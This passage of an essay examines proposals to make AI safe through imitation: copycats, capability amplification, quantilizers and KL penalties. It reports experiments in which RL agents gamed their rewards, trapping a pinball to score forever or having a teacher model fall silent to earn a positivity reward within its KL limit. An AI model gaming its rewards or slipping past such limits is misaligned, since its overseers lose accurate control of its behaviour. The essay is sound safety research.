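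In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a later system from the same company, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

These results show that a model that begins as an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from, and not only by making fewer slips. Nobody had written down the set of 512 points before, so the model could not have copied it, and a vote among mathematicians would not have produced it.

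They are much weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens existing ones. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, and nobody has reported how the base versions would do on the same problems. The models could also use tools and try many approaches, and a proof checker could reject the failures. Yue and colleagues used much smaller models and short training runs, and suggested that larger-scale training might give different results.

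The distinction between sharpening an existing ability and creating a new one may also matter less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10^301, so no practical number of attempts would be enough. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% per step, the chance becomes 37%. The training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but this gave it a new ability to complete whole proofs.

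Proof checkers also catch mistakes that people have copied from each other. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to the company's report, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A model trained only to predict those pages would have learned the errors too.

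## Proposals to keep AI safe by having it imitate people

Reinforcement learning can make a model outperform the people it learned from, but it can also produce behaviour that nobody expected or wanted. An AI that acted as a person would in its place should be easier to trust, because we have long experience of what people do and how they go wrong. Several researchers have tried to design safe AI around this idea. They have to explain how such a system could be more useful than the people it copies, and whether the improvements would make it unsafe.

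### The copycat

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, discusses the simplest design in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. The design is a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would in its place, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

Christiano still thinks the design is seriously flawed, because machines and people have different abilities. He imagines a person who stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures, the robot imitates the person best if it knocks the blocks over every time.

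Minimising reverse KL divergence, which some developers use for distillation, gives this result. The person never takes ten seconds, so the divergence is infinite if the robot has any chance of a slow success, but only ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, if it always fails. The robot therefore fails 100% of the time, compared with the person's 5%, even though it can do the task, because the mistake is the only part of the person's behaviour that it can reproduce. An engineer would soon notice that the robot never stacks anything, but it would be harder to notice that a model had copied the style of an expert's contracts and little of the expertise.

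In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person could do the task in a way that is easier to copy. The AI tries to pass as the person, and a second AI guesses which of them did the work. The person has to complete the task every time, but otherwise tries to pass as the AI. In the block-stacking example, the person would learn to stack slowly. Both AIs are rewarded only for the guessing game, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. But the AI can learn only what it and the person can do in the same way, so if the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI can't learn to move at all.

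### Many copies of a person

A model that imitates people could also go far beyond unaided human ability if the people it imitates use AI systems themselves, as Christiano points out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*.

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives the example of a person who wants to know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and whose assistant can't answer. The person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each will dissolve in a litre. The assistant answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Developers could train a new model to imitate the person and assistant together, make it the next assistant, and repeat. Christiano and Amodei, who worked on the method at OpenAI, hoped it would let people supervise tasks they could neither perform nor judge directly.

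After many rounds, the ideal result would resemble a huge organization staffed by copies of one person, each working on a small part of the problem. Suppose a task consists of 100 small questions, and a copy answers each correctly 95% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.6%. If five copies answer each question and the majority decides, the chance rises to 89%. This assumes the errors are random and not misconceptions that all the copies share.

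Some tasks may be impossible to divide. Christiano imagines copies that each work for one day, have never encountered calculus, and must together write a good textbook on general relativity. No copy could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, none of which understood the sentences it was writing. He calls this a hard problem and does not claim to have solved it.

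Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that all the parts can work at once. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he complains that each answer to one of his objections seems to make another difficulty worse. Copying errors are one such difficulty. A small difference between the person and the copy may not matter in one conversation, but it could matter a great deal when millions of copies rely on each other's work. More checking would help only if the copies can recognize the mistakes.

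### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, introduced in a 2016 workshop paper, allows limited optimization. The designer supplies a score for each action and a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The system ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. It imitates people when q = 1 and, as q approaches 0, picks the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

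Taylor's main result limits the harm that a bad score can cause. The probability of an action inside the best fraction rises from γ(a) to γ(a)/q, and the probability of an action outside it falls to zero. So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that the action causes, which the score may leave out and which can't be negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

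Σ_a Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be from imitating people, or 100 times at q = 0.01. Suppose that one in a million human-like plans would cause a disaster. If all the disastrous plans have scores in the top 1%, the quantilizer picks one of them with a probability of one in 10,000. A system that always took the highest-scoring plan would cause a disaster every time if that plan were disastrous. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other method that keeps to the same limit on harm does better.

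The limit can still be too loose to be useful. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version that compares gains with losses. If human-like actions cause a hidden loss of 1 point on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a hidden loss of up to 100 points. It is guaranteed to beat plain imitation only if it raises the visible score by more than 99 points.

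The guarantee also requires a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half of human-like plans do 1,000 points of unmeasured harm and the other half do 1,000 points of unmeasured good. Imitation then does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

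Another problem is that the risk multiplies over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each of which people take one time in 1,000, independently, so that a person takes all three with a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately at q = 0.01 could take each with a probability of 10%, and all three with a probability of one in 1,000, which is a million times the human rate. Choosing among complete plans would limit the increase to 100 times, but there are far more plans to compare. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an efficient algorithm for a simplified model of repeated decisions, under an added assumption about how harm arises.

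A language model could supply the human-like actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling several plans from the model and returning the one with the best score. With 100 samples, the probability that a given plan is among them, and so can be returned, is at most 100γ(a), the same limit as at q = 0.01. But the essay argues that this may not help much, because the probability of an extraordinary success also rises by at most a factor of 100, so a one-in-a-billion plan is still very unlikely. Drawing more samples makes the system more capable, but it also loosens the limit on harm and makes the model more likely to imitate someone dangerous, or a fictional AI that pretends to be a helpful expert.

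Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, with a score that only partly matched the real goal. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score, and in pinball the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring recordings of human play, avoided the worst of these exploits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, possibly because they had too few examples. The best 1% of the recordings amounts to about 38 for the hopping robot and only 4 for pinball.

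### Whether imitation limits capability

These proposals would be of little use if imitators could never do more than people. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science. A model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have explained the world with Newtonian mechanics, and people had to form and test hypotheses to get beyond that. Silver and Sutton want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

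Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting text can require more than human intelligence. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Someone who writes "3,127, 53, 59" only has to multiply 53 by 59, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 3,127. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still do the multiplication easily, but there is no known practical way to do the factoring on an ordinary computer. Similarly, perfectly predicting the results section of a scientific paper would require predicting how the experiment turned out.

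The example shows that a model can keep improving at the training task beyond human level, but not that training will get it there. A model that can't factor large numbers just has a slightly higher loss. Better prediction also doesn't always lead to better answers, since a perfect predictor of weak chess players plays like a weak player even if it could find better moves. Yudkowsky's argument is about what a model may have to compute, while the proof about averages is about how well it performs when sampled at temperature 1.

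Whether imitation limits capability therefore depends on the kind of capability:

- **Accuracy at each step.** Voting or a low temperature can lift this limit where errors are random, and a test or a reward for being right can lift it where they are shared.
- **Length of tasks.** People finish long tasks partly because they catch their mistakes. With an error rate of 1% per step, catching 90% of errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to about 90%. An imitator can learn to do this if the records include corrections, but a published text rarely includes its abandoned drafts. Version histories, amplification with checks, and rewards for completing the whole task could all help.
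- **Breadth.** Imitation alone can lift this limit, because a model can learn each subject from different people.
- **New discoveries.** A model can combine facts that no single person knew. It can also make many attempts. If a human-like attempt at a proof succeeds one time in a million, three million independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. But something has to recognize the success, such as a proof checker.

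Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) says that proposals to imitate human reasoning would probably produce faster thinking rather than better thinking. This view may underrate speed. A thousand copies that each think a hundred times as fast as a person could do more than a century of one person's work in a day, and some discoveries may need only that much ordinary effort. The limit Silver and Sutton describe matters more when progress depends on new experiments or on ideas that no amount of human-like effort is likely to produce.

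Search made a chess imitator much stronger, and models that started as imitators have found new mathematics, so the limit on discoveries can be overcome. But the methods that overcome it select for results as well as for resemblance to people. Picking one attempt in three million is like running a quantilizer with q set to one in three million, which allows harm to grow by a factor of up to three million. That is acceptable if a proof checker picks the attempt and the output is only a proof. If a trading plan is picked for how much money it makes, it may be the plan that best exploits a loophole.

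### Human error rates at machine scale

A system with the same error rate as people can still be much more dangerous, because it may act far more often. Suppose a clerk processes 50 payments a day and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account. The clerk makes one mistake every 200 working days, which colleagues can easily correct. A perfect copy of the clerk that processes ten million payments a day makes 1,000 mistakes a day.

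Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million uses without a failure. Someone who wants the system to fail can keep trying. A person who received the same improper request a million times would become suspicious, but a model that handles each conversation separately has no information about the earlier requests.

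Lowering a model's sampling temperature can remove many rare mistakes, but it also removes rare good behaviour. Suppose carrying out a harmful order took ten people like Milgram's participants, of whom 65% obeyed. If each decided independently, all ten would obey only 1.3% of the time. Ten copies of a model that always gave the most common response would obey every time, so an institution that relies on someone objecting would lose that protection.

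For a single decision, we can calculate how much sharpening changes the risk. A system that always takes an action people take 65% of the time makes that action about 1.5 times as common. For long texts, there is no useful limit on the increase, because the most probable text may be one that people would write less than once in a trillion times. Evidence that ordinary human behaviour is safe is then only weak evidence that the sharpened system is safe.

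Researchers disagree about whether imitation is safe even without sharpening. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that because people make decisions partly by planning, a model that predicts those decisions well may learn to plan too, and its planning might serve a different goal from theirs. Such a model could match people in every situation in its training data but differ from them in a new one. Better average prediction would make this less likely in familiar situations, but it doesn't determine what the model does in unfamiliar ones.

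In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano writes that imitation methods may "simply stop working" as systems become more capable, leading developers to replace or supplement them. Arguments that pure imitation is safe would then no longer apply to the systems people use.

### Staying close to an imitator

When developers train a model with RLHF, they usually include a KL penalty, which keeps it close to the model trained by imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not prevent bad behaviour, because the penalty keeps the model close to an imitator rather than to the people themselves.

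If an imitator does something with probability p, a model that always does it has a KL divergence from the imitator of at least ln(1/p) nats, and exactly that if it changes nothing else. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a model to always do something that the imitator does one time in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats allows it to always do something that the imitator does one time in 485 million.

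Suppose people would never take a certain action. An imitator that has seen a million people in the same situation can't be sure of this, and might reasonably give the action a probability of one in a million. A model that always takes the action has an infinite divergence from people, but a divergence of only 13.8 nats from the imitator. With a thousand times as much data, the divergence from the imitator rises only to 20.7 nats.

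Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and favours short programs. Any program that predicts people well can be extended with the instruction "after event E, do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, the old and new programs have made exactly the same predictions, so the data fit both equally well. The imitator favours the old program only because it is shorter. If the added instruction takes 100 bits, the new program starts with 2^−100 times the weight of the old one, and the penalty for switching to its behaviour is at most about 69 nats, however long that behaviour lasts. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely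 slowly.

They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open base model, played a student in a conversation, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and the teacher had a fixed KL limit for the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Starting the silence used up much of the limit, but continuing it used little more, because the base model gave a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. Language models get stuck repeating a phrase for a similar reason.

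With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less often. GPT-3.5, as judge, still rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from people than from the imitator. Longer conversations with the same total limit had at least as large a share of silent replies, although the average divergence per token was lower.

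The experiment covered only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little, and the teacher's silence was not catastrophic. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and the experiment didn't test whether strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are generally simple. But the experiment did show that a model can use a small KL allowance to switch to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. Quantilizers have the same weakness when γ comes from a trained model. If that model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something people never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do it 1% of the time.

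As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 70%, 60% and 65%, and action B the remaining 30%, 40% and 35%. The imitator takes A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks the person in the remaining 10%. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so limiting a system's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the person. In theory, requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version that keeps the guarantee, and a system restricted in this way might miss useful strategies that no person would try.

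### What people want and how they err

Even a perfect version of this imitator would copy the person's mistakes, because the mistakes are part of the person's behaviour. Removing them requires knowing what the person was trying to do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

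The driver who turned right four times out of five illustrates the problem. Suppose that the probability of a right turn is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_R − r_L))),

where r_R and r_L measure how much she wants to turn right and left, and β measures how reliably she acts on her wishes. A probability of 80% means that β(r_R − r_L) = ln 4, or about 1.39. She may be fairly unreliable (β = 1) and clearly prefer right, by 1.39. She may be very reliable (β = 10) and barely prefer right, by 0.14. With β = −1, she prefers left by 1.39 and usually does the opposite of what she wants. All three fit the record equally well.

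A longer record would give a more precise figure than 80%, but the same explanations would still fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation, that behaviour would be compatible with any set of wishes, given a suitable account of how the person turns wishes into actions.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It doesn't help here. Any full explanation of the driver's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three useless explanations are almost that short:

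- She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite, and always fails.
- She wants nothing, and only follows habits.

The explanation we would accept has to separate her wishes from her lapses, so it probably takes longer to state.

People work out each other's aims every day by making assumptions, and a few modest assumptions about human error might be enough for a machine to do the same. Suppose the driver turns right on 80% of days, and we assume that she misses an intended turn 5% of the time, whichever way she means to go. If she intends to turn right on a share x of days, then 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.8, so x is about 83%. She therefore means to turn left on about one day in six, and a system that removed all her left turns would remove some that she wants to make. If we assume instead that she misses 20% of her turns, x is 100% and every left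 turn is a mistake.

This reply is compatible with the theorem, which shows that some assumptions are necessary but doesn't rule out modest ones. Whether modest assumptions are enough depends on the kind of mistake. Assuming that people choose what they want more often than not works well for random slips. But it fails for the bat-and-ball puzzle, where it would suggest that most people want to give the wrong answer, "10 cents".

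People's later corrections, such as bug fixes, can reveal some shared errors. Most people would agree to treat a choice as an error if the person takes it back after an explanation, but this is an assumption, since someone may change a good answer under pressure. Corrections also miss errors that people stand by after the explanation. For example, most of the strict matchers in Koehler and James's guessing game still did not prefer maximizing after comparing the two strategies. A system that relied on their corrections would treat matching as their intention.
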